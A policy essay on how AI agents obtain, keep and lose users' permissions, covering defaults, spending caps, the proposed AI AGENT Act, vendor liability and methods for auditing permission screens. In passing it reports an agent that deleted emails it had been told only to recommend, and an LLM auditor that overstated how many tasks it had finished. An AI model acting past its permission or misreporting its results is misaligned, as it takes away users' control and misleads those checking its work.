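Making refusal as easy as acceptance doesn't fix a bad default. Zweifel-Keegan observes that when a setting is on from the start, leaving it alone is always easier than changing it, so true symmetry can begin only when the person decides to act. The Honda order, for example, required a "Reject All" button but didn't require Honda to switch off advertising cookies for people who never opened the tool. An agent vendor could likewise preselect a broad mode, provide an excellent revoke button, and still keep most of its users in that mode.

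Revoking permission also doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as giving out Matt Robb's home address. Easy revocation therefore helps the user less when an action is harder to reverse.

Equal ease may even be wrong when one mistake does far more harm than the other. A user who wrongly refuses to let an agent spend money loses some convenience and can grant the permission tomorrow, but a user who wrongly grants it could lose hundreds of euros. This is a good reason to make granting slower than refusing. Both the GDPR and California's rule allow this, because they only forbid making the protective choice harder.

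California applies similar reasoning to identity checks. Businesses may verify who is asking before they disclose or delete someone's data, but not before they stop selling it, because an impostor who opts out on another person's behalf does little or no harm. An agent vendor could likewise require a fingerprint before the agent may spend money, but no identity check to stop it.

Stopping an agent can be riskier than letting it run, for instance if it pays the rent or reorders medicine. The revocation screen could state the consequence beside the button, such as "Friday's rent payment will not go out", without adding a step. Vendors will be tempted to describe every revocation as dangerous, so a regulator should let them require an extra step only in a short list of cases.

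### Expiry dates, reconfirmation and friction

An expiry date limits the harm from a bad default, because the permission eventually lapses if the user does nothing. Trojanowski recommends that a user's consent to an agent always expire, ideally after a single transaction, and that the agent ask again before any operation that needs greater powers. He also warns of approval fatigue, and the results from Anthropic's testers suggest he is right to worry.

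The number of extra questions depends heavily on the schedule. Suppose a user has twelve standing grants: six to read data, four to send messages and two to spend money. If all of them expire monthly, the user faces 144 renewals a year. If permission to read lasts a year, permission to send three months and permission to spend one month, the total falls to 46, which is less than one a week. By comparison, an agent that took 20 actions a day and asked before each would produce 7,300 prompts a year. (All these figures are invented.)

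Expiry also leads to fewer questions than periodic reconfirmation. The agent doesn't have to ask for an expired permission again until a task needs it, so unused permissions disappear without a prompt, and the user decides on the others with a real task in view. But useful permissions can lapse unnoticed, as happened to British banking customers under the 90-day rule. A warning a few days ahead makes sense when a lapse would interrupt something important.

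With periodic reconfirmation, the vendor asks users on a fixed date whether to renew a permission, whether or not the agent needs it. The main benefit is reminding people of permissions they have forgotten. But it also gives the vendor a regular chance to put a large "Renew all" button in front of a busy user. A yearly list would be safer if it showed what the agent had done with each permission, such as "sent 214 messages, the last on 3 May", with "Keep" and "Stop" buttons of equal size beside each entry.

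Deliberate friction adds effort only when the user makes a risky grant, so it causes less fatigue than either expiry or reconfirmation. But holding down a button, as Fortnite's players now do to buy something, prevents accidents without making anyone think about the price. Users would probably just click away a second "Are you sure?" Typing a monthly spending limit, as on the neutral consent page, would be more useful because the user has to consider the amount.

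It would be sensible to combine expiry dates that depend on risk, a spending limit that the user types in, and a yearly list of permissions in place of frequent reconfirmation. How long each permission should last is still a guess. A vendor could test this by randomly assigning users different expiry dates, then comparing how often each group renews permissions they no longer want and loses ones they still need.

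## Limits that hold whatever the user clicked

Equal buttons, expiry dates and yearly lists of permissions help only if users notice a problem and act on it, and many won't. Legislators could set limits that protect even a person who clicked "always allow" without reading it. They could require narrow permissions for new users, cap what an agent may do without asking, require the vendor to put the user's interests first, or make the vendor pay when the agent causes a loss.

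### The trouble with off switches

The same debate is already under way in Europe over addictive design. Article 17 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act covers features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks that reward daily visits. Companies' main duty would be to let users turn these features off. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that this leaves people to protect themselves against designs that companies deliberately test and profit from.

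The European Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone. It rejected this partly because it worried about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal finds this hard to accept, since people can enjoy a service without wanting its owner to keep testing ways to keep them using it. In the Commission's own consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in to such features. That is weak evidence about the wider public, because it leaves out everyone who opposed EU action and because respondents chose to take part.

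Confusing controls also carry a political risk. Companies made cookie consent hard to navigate, and people's frustration then became an argument against privacy law. Domínguez de Olazábal fears the same will happen if people have to deal with another set of confusing controls. An off switch can also give a company a convenient defence, and so could the choice of autonomy levels that the act would require agent vendors to offer. If an agent spent too much, its vendor could answer that the user had picked full autonomy.

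The Commission's worry about consumers' experience is more justified for agents than for autoplay. Someone who installs an agent to order groceries will be annoyed if it can't buy anything until they change four settings. But the cookie experiments suggest that many people keep whatever setting they find, so a law that lets the vendor choose the default largely lets the vendor decide what the agent may do.

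### Narrow permissions at the start

A legal default might let a new agent read the accounts its user connects and draft messages, but not send anything or spend money. The user could widen each permission later. The GDPR already requires something similar for personal data. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, recommends a US privacy law that would limit agents to the data and access they need to carry out the user's instruction.

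Such a default protects people who never open the settings, but the vendor can still persuade them to change it. In 2010, a federal rule stopped American banks from charging overdraft fees on everyday debit card purchases and cash withdrawals unless the customer had opted in. Banks pressed customers to opt in, and those who overdrew most often were especially likely to agree, though some of them may have wanted the service. A default is less reliable protection when the company that applies it earns money from everyone who switches away from it, as an agent vendor may.

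### Caps on spending and irreversible actions

A legal spending cap still applies after the user has widened an agent's permissions. Contactless cards work this way in the EU, where a shopper can usually pay up to €50 by tapping, and the bank has to ask for the PIN again after a set total or number of payments. The law could similarly let an agent spend up to €100 per purchase and €300 a month without asking the user, and require confirmation above either limit (invented figures). With only the per-purchase limit, an agent could make twenty bad purchases of €90 without confirmation.

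A delay can serve the same purpose for actions other than spending. A messaging service could hold an agent's first message to any new recipient for ten minutes, and a mail service could keep whatever the agent deletes for 30 days. The agent can continue its task while the user has time to reverse a mistake. Matt Robb could have used those ten minutes to stop his home address from reaching a stranger, if he had noticed the message in time.

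Limits on an agent have to be enforced by a system outside it. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe how a security researcher at Meta told an agent called OpenClaw to recommend emails for deletion and wait for approval, but the agent deleted emails anyway. A mail service that rejected the agent's delete requests would have stopped it.

Caps also block useful work. A ban on purchases above €100 would make an agent useless to a café owner who orders €3,000 of stock a week. A cap that only requires the user to confirm larger purchases is much milder. If an agent makes 30 purchases a month and three cost more than €100, the user sees only three prompts and may read them. The right figures will also change as prices rise and agents improve, so a legislature would do better to let a regulator set them.

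### The AI AGENT Act

The most detailed American proposal would give a regulator that power. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the AI AGENT Act as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026. He is the only sponsor in the official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The quotations and finer details below come from the 29 June discussion draft, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). Individual clauses may have changed since then, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same main parts in its analysis of the introduced bill.

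The bill would give users of any online platform with more than 50 million American customers the right to appoint an agent to shop, manage their account or handle their posts there "on the same terms as a user". The platform would have to provide an interface for outside agents on fair terms, with access equivalent to its own agent's. A shopper on Amazon could therefore use a rival company's agent. If a platform rejected an agent on security grounds, the agent's vendor would have 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC.

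The FTC would have to write rules within 180 days of the law's enactment to ensure that users can easily revoke an agent's authority and that the platform is notified promptly. The platform could then shut the agent out without the vendor's cooperation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would identify or develop technical standards for limited permissions and real-time revocation.

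An agent would owe its user a set of duties. It could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, and it would have to show the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It could use personal data only as far as the service required, and never for advertising, profiling or sale. It would have to record its actions in real time and give the user those records on request. It could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific and revocable permission, and the second agent would owe the user the same duties.

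No click could remove these duties, because the draft rules out waiver by contract, by terms of service or "by any form of user consent". A vendor could not defend a self-serving purchase by pointing to an "always allow" button. But the click might still matter, because the agent has to follow the user's directions. A vendor would argue that choosing unlimited purchasing was a direction, and that it changed what the user could reasonably expect. Courts would have to decide how much weight to give a click that the vendor's own design had encouraged.

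Vendors would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use the platforms' interfaces, and the FTC could remove vendors that breached their duties from the register. The FTC could also decide how much access agents get in particular kinds of business, taking into account privacy, financial security and personal safety. It could probably use this power to impose narrow starting permissions or spending caps, but the draft doesn't require it to.

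Registration could begin with a vendor's statement that it complies, which the FTC or an approved certifier would have 180 days to evaluate. A certificate would create a presumption that the vendor met its duties, which the FTC could rebut with evidence. No single vendor or platform could own a certifier or supply most of its revenue. However, a certifier could still earn all its income from ten vendors, with a tenth coming from each. Suppliers of cookie banners similarly depended on websites that wanted consent.

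The bill would treat a breach as a violation of an FTC rule, so the FTC could seek civil penalties for a first offence, as it could in the Amazon case. Each affected user would count as a separate violation. The maximum penalty per violation was $53,088 in 2025, so a breach affecting the 22,000 nudged users in the earlier forecast could in theory lead to penalties of about $1.2 billion. Courts can set a far lower penalty, and the FTC would have to show that the vendor knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the rule.

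The draft bill doesn't regulate the permission screen, so a vendor could still preselect its broadest mode. Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill doesn't address agents that work through the user's own browser. Vendors could use such agents to avoid the bill's limits, just as they could to avoid strict rules on OAuth pages.

As of early December 2026, the bill still appears to be with the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and a member will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects look poor. A Republican blocked an AI safety bill of Warner's in the Senate, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits,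 not new rules, to keep AI safe.

### The case for treating vendors as fiduciaries

A fiduciary must by law put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. Warner's office wrote in *A Framework for America’s AI Future* (2026) that an agent with access to a person's mail, shopping accounts and credit cards "must behave in a fiduciary-like manner". Genasci Smith and colleagues go further and want Congress to make fiduciaries of the companies that build and run agents.

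The argument for these limits starts from the weakness of disclosure. A notice that a vendor earns commissions helps only people who have the time and skill to assess it and another vendor they can use. An agent's user may never see the options it rejected, and may have told it not to stop for approval. Amazon's shopping agent, for example, can buy from other shops on a customer's behalf, but Amazon doesn't tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives.

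Existing law probably won't impose the duty. It treats software as a tool of the person using it, and a company becomes a customer's legal agent only if the customer directly controls what the company does. Congress would therefore have to create the duty. Genasci Smith and colleagues would place it on companies because a program has no assets to pay a judgment. Warner's draft is less clear about who is responsible. It places the duties on the AI agent, requires the vendor to take reasonable measures, and makes the vendor answerable for "a pattern or practice" of violations, so one bad purchase might not be enough.

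Under the Stanford proposal, vendors would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, and could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would also need the user's consent before the agent took certain high-stakes actions. The rules on data and high-stakes actions rely on consent, so they bring back the consent screen and its problems. Warner's ban on using the data for advertising is stronger, because a vendor can't nudge users into waiving it.

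Genasci Smith and colleagues deliberately limit the proposed duty to times when an agent acts with a user's authority, and they would begin with health care and finance, where professionals already owe such duties. They accept that private lawsuits would not be enough, because a person whose agent picks a more expensive hotel usually doesn't find out and has lost too little to sue. They would also make vendors report serious incidents to the FTC. Warner's bill doesn't require vendors to adopt NIST's standards once they exist, so the brief recommends making adoption a condition of registration.

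### Can anyone enforce loyalty?

Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers University, doubts in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that regulators have the tools yet. Goodman points out that shoppers weigh price against quality, status and ethics, and an agent may have to guess how a particular user does this. If the agent picks the more expensive hotel, it may have misjudged the user's taste or favoured its vendor's partner, and it can be hard to tell which.

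That is a serious problem when judging a single purchase, but less so when judging thousands. If an agent picks certain hotels 40% of the time when they pay commission, but only 25% of the time when no hotel does (invented figures), users' tastes can't explain the difference.

Goodman also doubts the records, because a good record would show what an agent did and why, and there is no reliable way to record the reasons. When several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad result to any one of them. But the draft requires only records of actions. A log showing that the agent viewed a $1,200 room and then booked one for $2,400 would help the user even without an explanation.

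The FTC's independence is also a concern. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. Goodman thinks the registration scheme in particular may assume more independence than the FTC now has. An administration could approve friendly vendors quickly and find reasons to remove others from the register. The FTC's workload would also be heavy, because the draft defines vendors to include people who run an agent only for themselves. A hobbyist with an open-source agent would apparently have to register with the FTC before using it to shop.

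Vague duties could also make agents less useful. Many ordinary purchases carry a foreseeable risk of harm, such as volatile shares or shoes that may not fit. A vendor facing a penalty for each affected user might have its agent refuse such tasks or ask about every detail, which would bring back the prompts that people click away. The FTC could make this less likely by stating what is enough to comply, such as getting the user to confirm a price limit.

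### Making the vendor pay

Agents get "more data, more trust, more access, and even less responsibility", as the Consumer Federation of America wrote in *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*. Liability rules address responsibility directly by deciding who pays when something goes wrong. They can also change what a vendor wants its permission screen to achieve.

Suppose an unlimited purchasing mode earns the vendor an extra $5 per user per year, and one user in 20 loses $200 to a bad purchase (invented figures). The average loss is $10 per user. If users bear that loss, the vendor gains $5 from each person it nudges into the mode. Making the vendor bear it removes the reason to nudge, because the vendor would then lose an average of $5 per user.

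Warner's bill leaves this question open. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and vendors, or specify when an agent can legally bind its user. The June draft would create a working group on fraud, misuse and mistakes involving agents, but the group would look at harm to businesses and the government, not to users. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue.

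Other proposals would make lawsuits easier. U.S. Senator Dick Durbin's bill, *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025), has separate sections on the liability of AI developers and of the companies that deploy their systems. According to PYMNTS, a draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn borrows from Durbin's bill and would let users sue over financial injury. Such injury could include a bad purchase. Senator Josh Hawley's planned bill, described in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), is about attacks by agents and probably wouldn't cover bad purchases.

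The FTC may not need a new law for every case. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that the FTC considers a company responsible under consumer protection law for what its autonomous agents do. It is less certain how far that responsibility extends when an agent acts for a customer. In the Perplexity case, the appeals court treated the agent's access to Amazon as the user's own.

### Who pays for the hotel?

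Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. Suppose the user had accepted a preselected mode that allows unlimited purchases. The agent books a non-refundable room for $2,400 when a comparable one costs $1,200. It may have misunderstood "good", or it may have favoured a hotel that pays the vendor a commission. The table shows who would probably bear the extra $1,200.

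| Rule | The agent misunderstood | The agent favoured a hotel that pays commission |
|---|---|---|
| Current American law | The user | The user, unless they can prove deception |
| Narrow permissions at the start | Nobody, if the user sees the price and refuses. The user, if they approve it or have since allowed unlimited purchases | The same |
| Confirmation required above $500 | Nobody, if the user refuses. The user, if they approve | The same |
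| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | The user, unless the FTC finds a pattern of careless bookings and wins refunds | The user, unless the FTC finds a pattern of disloyal bookings and wins refunds |
| Stanford's duty of loyalty | The user | The vendor, if somebody discovers why the agent chose the hotel |
| Liability for carelessness | The vendor, if the user can prove carelessness | The vendor, if the user can prove carelessness |
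| Liability without proof of fault | The vendor | The vendor |

Under current law, the user's click makes the charge hard to dispute. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but the limit doesn't apply if the cardholder gave somebody authority to make the charge. The user could argue that a manipulative screen can't confer real authority, but proving that in court would probably cost more than $1,200. The hotel has done nothing wrong in the first version of the story and will want to keep the money.

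A confirmation can prevent the loss only if the user reads it. A prompt that shows "$2,400, non-refundable" is easier to understand than the commands that Anthropic's testers approved, so people may do better with it, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Liability without proof of fault favors users most but is the hardest to administer. People who regret an expensive trip would have a reason to blame the agent, and vendors would raise their prices or refuse to let agents book hotels. The law would need a definition of a bad purchase that doesn't depend on taste.

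Under European payment law, a bank generally bears the loss if it lets through a payment the customer hadn't authorised without requiring strong authentication, such as a card and a PIN together. A legislator could apply the same idea to agents by making the vendor bear the loss on any purchase above the cap that the user didn't confirm, whatever mode the user had chosen. The vendor would then owe the $1,200 unless it could show that the user had approved the price. Below the cap, users would bear the cost of the agent's misjudgements, unless the agent had put a commission ahead of the user's interests, in which case the vendor would pay.

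## Auditing permission screens and what happens behind them

Vendors will keep careful records of clicks if showing that the user approved a bad purchase lets them avoid paying for it. Those records mean little unless somebody has checked what the screen showed the user and what the agent could do afterwards. A screen can look fair even when the agent ignores the user's answer, as Claude did with its email drafts.

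No regulator appears to have published a procedure for auditing agents' permission screens. The procedure proposed below draws on cookie research and on Michael and Roesner's tests of commercial agents.

### Seven steps

Suppose a regulator wants to audit an assistant that handles mail and shopping and runs in browsers, on phones and on desktop computers.

1. Record every way to grant, refuse and revoke each permission on each device. The auditor opens new accounts, films the screen and notes every choice, including those that appear in pop-ups or in conversation. Older accounts matter too, because existing users may see a notice that new users never get.
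2. Count the steps on each path, and compare the size, contrast and position of the buttons. These are the measures of symmetry described earlier, and the auditor takes them separately for each device.
3. Compare the screen's claims with the access the agent received. The auditor fills a test mailbox with invented messages, chooses "read only" and tells the agent to send a reply. The mail service's records show which scopes the token carried, so the auditor doesn't have to take the vendor's word for it.
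4. Revoke each permission and try to use it again: at once, an hour later, in an old conversation and through a task scheduled beforehand. The auditor can also plant an invented fact in the mailbox, such as a cousin's unusual name, and ask about it after revoking access. If the agent still knows the name, the vendor has kept data from the mailbox.
5. Request the vendor's own experiments on its screens, with the rates at which people accepted, refused and later revoked.
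6. Run an independent randomised comparison between the vendor's screen and a fair one.
7. Repeat the relevant steps after any update that changes a screen, a default or the agent's powers.

The third step needs many trials because an agent's behavior can vary from one trial to the next. If an agent asks for approval in all 50 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. After 300 trials without a failure, that upper limit falls to about 1%, which is a more suitable standard for actions that spend money.

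An auditor can do the first four steps without the vendor's cooperation. The fifth needs legal powers, and the sixth needs either the vendor's help or a working copy of its screens.

### What acceptance rates can't prove

Vendors will probably offer acceptance rates first, since they already collect them. But a vendor can have a higher acceptance rate than another even if its screen influences users less. Suppose 80% of one vendor's users choose the broad mode, compared with 55% of another's (all the figures in this example are invented). If 78% of the first vendor's users would choose it on a fair screen, that vendor's design adds only two percentage points. If only 35% of the second vendor's users would do so, that vendor's design adds 20.

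Changes in the rate over time can mislead in the same way. The rate may rise after a redesign because the agent has become more useful or because different kinds of customers have started buying it.

The vendor's own randomised tests are much better evidence, because they compare similar people at the same time. An auditor should ask for every version the vendor tried, how many people saw each one, and which measure the vendor used to choose between them. A vendor that dropped a clearer screen because fewer people granted access would have trouble justifying that choice. Internal documents of this kind were central to the FTC's complaints against Amazon and Epic.

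Even a difference found in a randomised test shows only that the screen changed people's answers. To find out whether people regret those answers, the auditor has to ask them again later, as in the experiment proposed earlier for new users.

### How many people the comparison needs

Before running the test, an auditor has to choose the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose 50% of people choose the broad mode on the fair screen, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 60% on the vendor's. By convention, researchers use a significance level of 5%, which means that if the two screens had the same effect, the auditor would wrongly find a difference one time in 20. They also aim for 80% power, which means the test would detect a real difference of the chosen size four times in five.

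The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates, and 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.842, the values for 5% significance and 80% power. For rates of 50% and 60%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or 385 people per group. A slightly stricter version gives 388, so about 390 is a sensible target.

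Detecting a rise to only 55% takes about 1,565 people per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample needed. Detecting an effect as large as the 22 percentage points that Nouwens and colleagues measured for cookies would take only about 76 people per group.

Real audits need more people than this. If a fifth of the participants drop out, the auditor has to recruit about 490 per group to keep 390. An auditor who wants separate results for phones and computers needs a full sample for each. Testing eight screens at the 5% level gives about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm, even if every screen is fair. A stricter threshold lowers that risk but raises the required sample to about 630 per group for each screen.

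Small studies help a vendor that wants a clean result. With 50 people per group, a test would miss a real 10-point effect about five times in six, and the vendor could truthfully report no significant difference. Auditors should therefore publish the range of effects that fits their data. With 390 people per group, that range extends about seven points either side of the estimate.

At a hypothetical fee of €10 per participant, the smaller study would cost €7,800 and the larger one about €31,000, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Making the choice realistic for paid participants is harder. New customers of the real product would be better participants, but only the vendor can assign them to different screens.

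### A language model as inspector

Software could take over part of the first two steps. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand built an auditor from OpenAI's GPT-5 model and a program that lets the model operate a browser. They tested it on the websites of 456 data brokers, which collect and sell personal information. Californians have a right to ask these companies what information they hold on them. The auditor followed the steps for making such a request, without submitting it, and reported which of eight dark patterns it found, with evidence for each.

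To measure its accuracy, the researchers needed human judgements on 100 of the sites. Two people labelled the first 20 independently, and their agreement was 52% on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. After they discussed their differences, agreement rose to 74% on the next 20, and one of them labelled the remaining 60 alone. Because identifying dark patterns is partly a matter of judgement, there is no perfect standard for testing a software auditor.

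The model was right in 70.8% of its judgements when its instructions only defined the patterns. Telling it to act as a regulatory auditor made it find more patterns but also raise more false alarms, and accuracy fell to 63.6%. The best version, which also had worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, reached 86.7%. It found 74.4% of the patterns that people had found, and 88% of its reports were correct. But many of the worked examples came from the same 100 sites, so accuracy on unfamiliar designs may be lower.

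It caught about 91% of the cases where a site added unnecessary steps, but only 40.5% of the cases where a site hid information. That is a serious weakness for auditing permission screens, where hiding a narrow mode behind a faint link is one of the most likely tricks.

The auditor also failed to finish 19% of the workflows, which the accuracy figures exclude. It tended to overstate its success, and on the 100 labelled sites it reported finishing 95% when it had finished 87%. Crashes and network problems caused about a quarter of the failures, and security checks such as CAPTCHAs caused another quarter. Newer models would probably handle complicated forms better, but CAPTCHAs are designed to block software.

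At about $0.52 per site, the whole survey would cost less than $240. Sun and colleagues recommend using such software to flag suspicious sites for human reviewers. At that price, it is worth having despite its errors.

An agent's permission screens would be harder to audit than a public web form. The auditing software would need accounts with realistic mail and purchases, and it would have to use them for weeks to catch repeated requests. It would also need to repeat each conversation many times, because the agent under audit might press for access in one and not in the next. Sun and colleagues tested each site only once. The audit would require a new set of human judgements on permission screens, and the auditing model should come from a company other than the vendor under audit. That model would also need to be tested for whether it falls for dark patterns, as web agents often do.

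### Tracking promises and screens over time

A single audit can't show when a screen changed. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (Guo, 2026) took monthly snapshots of 2,400 websites for nine months and compared each site's privacy policy with its cookie banner. A score from 0 to 1 measures how well the two match. A visible "Reject all" button counts for 0.4, optional cookies that start switched off for 0.3, refusal in at most two steps for 0.2, and a way to reopen the choice for 0.1. A site whose policy promises an easy, free choice would score 0.7 if its banner met the first two conditions but required three steps to refuse and offered no way to reopen the choice.

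The software that recognised banner designs scored 0.84 out of 1 on 240 hand-labelled snapshots, on a measure that accounts for both missed patterns and false alarms. It was weakest on hidden refusal buttons, at 0.78. No banner appeared on 19% of successful visits to European sites and 48% of those to sites in the American and Californian group. For sites elsewhere, the paper reports a banner in 63.6% of snapshots but no banner on 43% of successful visits. These figures can't both be right, so the paper's regional comparisons deserve some caution.

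The idea suits agents because vendors describe their permission modes in help pages that change often. A version for agents could check each month whether the claim "asks before sending" is still true. But ConsentDiff looks only at public pages, and Guo notes that it can't detect differences on a company's servers. For agents, it would need logged-in accounts, account services' records of each token's scopes, and screenshots from volunteers, since a vendor may show different people different screens. Monthly checks would also miss a week-long experiment that fell between them. And because the score compares screens with promises, a vendor could improve its score by promising less.

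### Measuring which button draws the eye

*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2025) puts a number on something inspectors could otherwise argue about at length, such as whether a grey button is too faint. The researchers took screenshots of about 2,500 websites in December 2024 and ran the banners through DeepRare, a computer vision model that scores every pixel from 0 to 255 by how much it stands out. They then used the pixel scores to calculate a score for each button.

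They then looked at 894 banners that offered all the choices the law requires. In 38.0% of them, the "accept" button stood out at least 7% more than the other buttons. The "reject" button did so in 7.6%. An older method, which checks only whether "accept" has a highlight colour, found the problem in 27.0% of the same banners. The rest used subtler means. For instance, buttons nearer the middle of the page stood out more, and refusals shown as text links stood out less.

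The researchers borrowed the 7% threshold from experiments on how well people notice differences in contrast and size, and did not track anyone's eyes. A prominent button doesn't necessarily change people's answers, and the cookie experiments gave mixed results on colour. A salience score is therefore good for choosing which screens to test on people, but too weak to prove manipulation by itself.

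Before using a tool that predicts where users look to audit an agent, an auditor should check its predictions against eye-tracking data from phone and desktop permission screens, including any that vary by user. The tool doesn't help with requests an agent makes in conversation, where the pressure comes from the wording.

### How vendors could game an audit

A vendor could show auditors a better screen than it shows everyone else. Websites already commonly vary what they show different visitors, though not necessarily to mislead auditors. When Grossman and colleagues visited about 1,000 European websites from both Paris and New York, 13.9% showed the American visitor a different banner or none. A vendor could identify likely auditors by their location, or by looking for accounts that are new, have an almost empty mailbox or connect from a data centre. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions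 tests for years because their software recognised the tests and reduced emissions during them.

Auditors' best defence against being shown different screens from other users is to be hard to recognise. They can open accounts months before using them, connect from ordinary homes and collect screen recordings from volunteers who already use the product. If the volunteers' screens differ from the auditors', the vendor has to explain why.

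A regulator could require vendors to let its automated auditor past their CAPTCHAs, but vendors would then know which visitor was the auditor. It seems best to use the automated auditor for broad coverage and undisclosed human testers to check its results.

A vendor that knows the date of the audit can improve its screens the week before and restore the old ones afterwards. Unannounced visits help, and so would requiring vendors to keep a dated copy of every screen version and record how many people saw it. A vendor could also wait until the third week of use to request more access, so the audit has to run longer than that.

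A vendor's statistics can mislead if they leave out some users. In the German cookie experiment, leaving out people who ignored the banner greatly inflated the apparent effect of pre-ticked boxes. A vendor could understate the effect of its permission screen by counting only users who opened the settings page, most of whom will have found the narrow mode. The regulator should define each rate before it asks for the data.

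### What Europe's compulsory audits have changed

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit every year. The first reports came out in late 2024. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 of 19 services with adverse or qualified opinions, though a company can fail overall because of a few of its many obligations. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found that most conclusions on the central duties to assess and reduce risks to society were positive, and that auditors had mainly checked whether the paperwork existed.

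*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that Facebook's auditor, EY, gave no opinion on the Digital Services Act's ban on manipulative interfaces, the rule closest to permission screens. The European Commission was already investigating Facebook on that point, and EY said the investigation might turn up evidence EY hadn't seen. For other obligations, EY copied the text of the law as its standard and added Meta's own definitions of vague terms. Its contract with Meta excluded opinions on how to interpret the law.

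Auditors also seem to have done little hands-on testing. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling but didn't keep users on it. The audit didn't mention this, though anyone who used the apps for a day could have noticed it. Holznagel did find the reports useful for revealing the companies' internal thresholds. An agent audit could similarly publish what a vendor counts as a "low-risk action".

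In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers. These methods suit an accounting system that works the same way every day, but not software that responds differently to each user. A company's explanations may also be false. The paper cites a study of accounts that had never posted a comment, in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for showing them 34% of the videos. Solarova and colleagues would have auditors simulate users and record how the system responds, much like the third and fourth steps above.

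There is little evidence that these audits change conduct. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative conclusions on the duties about risk. X declined to follow its recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation, and then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation. FTI also rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years running. Scott and Jahangir (2026) note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the site still refuses to check ages across its whole service, arguing that checks would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites.

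Clear rules and penalties seem to work better than the audits. According to Scott and Jahangir, most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, although this shows a change in their reports and not necessarily in their products. Cookie banners themselves have changed. Grossman and colleagues cite a study of 389 German websites in which the share of banners with both "accept" and "reject" buttons rose from 15% to 48% between 2021 and 2022, around the time of the French fines against Google and Facebook. Guo found that visible "Reject all" buttons became 9 percentage points more common after enforcement announcements. Neither result proves that enforcement caused the change, but there is no comparable evidence for the audits.

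Some of this law will soon apply to a company that sells agents. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT became a very large online search engine under the act on 31 August 2026 and must meet the extra duties by January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the duties cover its search function and that it is unclear how far they extend to ordinary chat. Permission screens are probably even further outside their scope, because the ban on manipulative interfaces applies to online platforms, not search engines. An auditor could therefore examine those screens only by treating them as part of a wider risk.

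### Choosing and paying the auditor

Under the European act, a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) confirms that each service undergoes the audit "at its own expense". An auditor that wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient, and the certifiers in Warner's bill would face similar pressure. Most companies have kept the same auditor. Albert counts only two of 19 services, X and AliExpress, that changed for the second round.

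Vendors can fund audits without choosing the auditors. A regulator could charge every large vendor a fee, pool the money and assign auditors for a fixed term of perhaps three years, during which the vendor couldn't dismiss them. Auditors would have to stop selling other services to the vendors they inspect. The regulator would write the criteria, so that no vendor could define "easy to revoke" for its own audit. A state body could do the audits instead, but it would have trouble hiring enough people who understand agents, and a government might pressure it.

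The work is also easy to divide. A regulator's technical staff or a specialist firm could test the screens and the agent, and university researchers could run the randomised comparison. Accountants are well suited to checking that the vendor handed over all its experiments.

These auditors would need test accounts with every feature switched on, the archive of screen versions, the results of the vendor's experiments, and logs of when the agent checked a permission and what it did next. They wouldn't need to read real users' mail. Outside researchers should be able to repeat the work. The Digital Services Act offers a model, since it lets approved researchers request internal data to study risks to society. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

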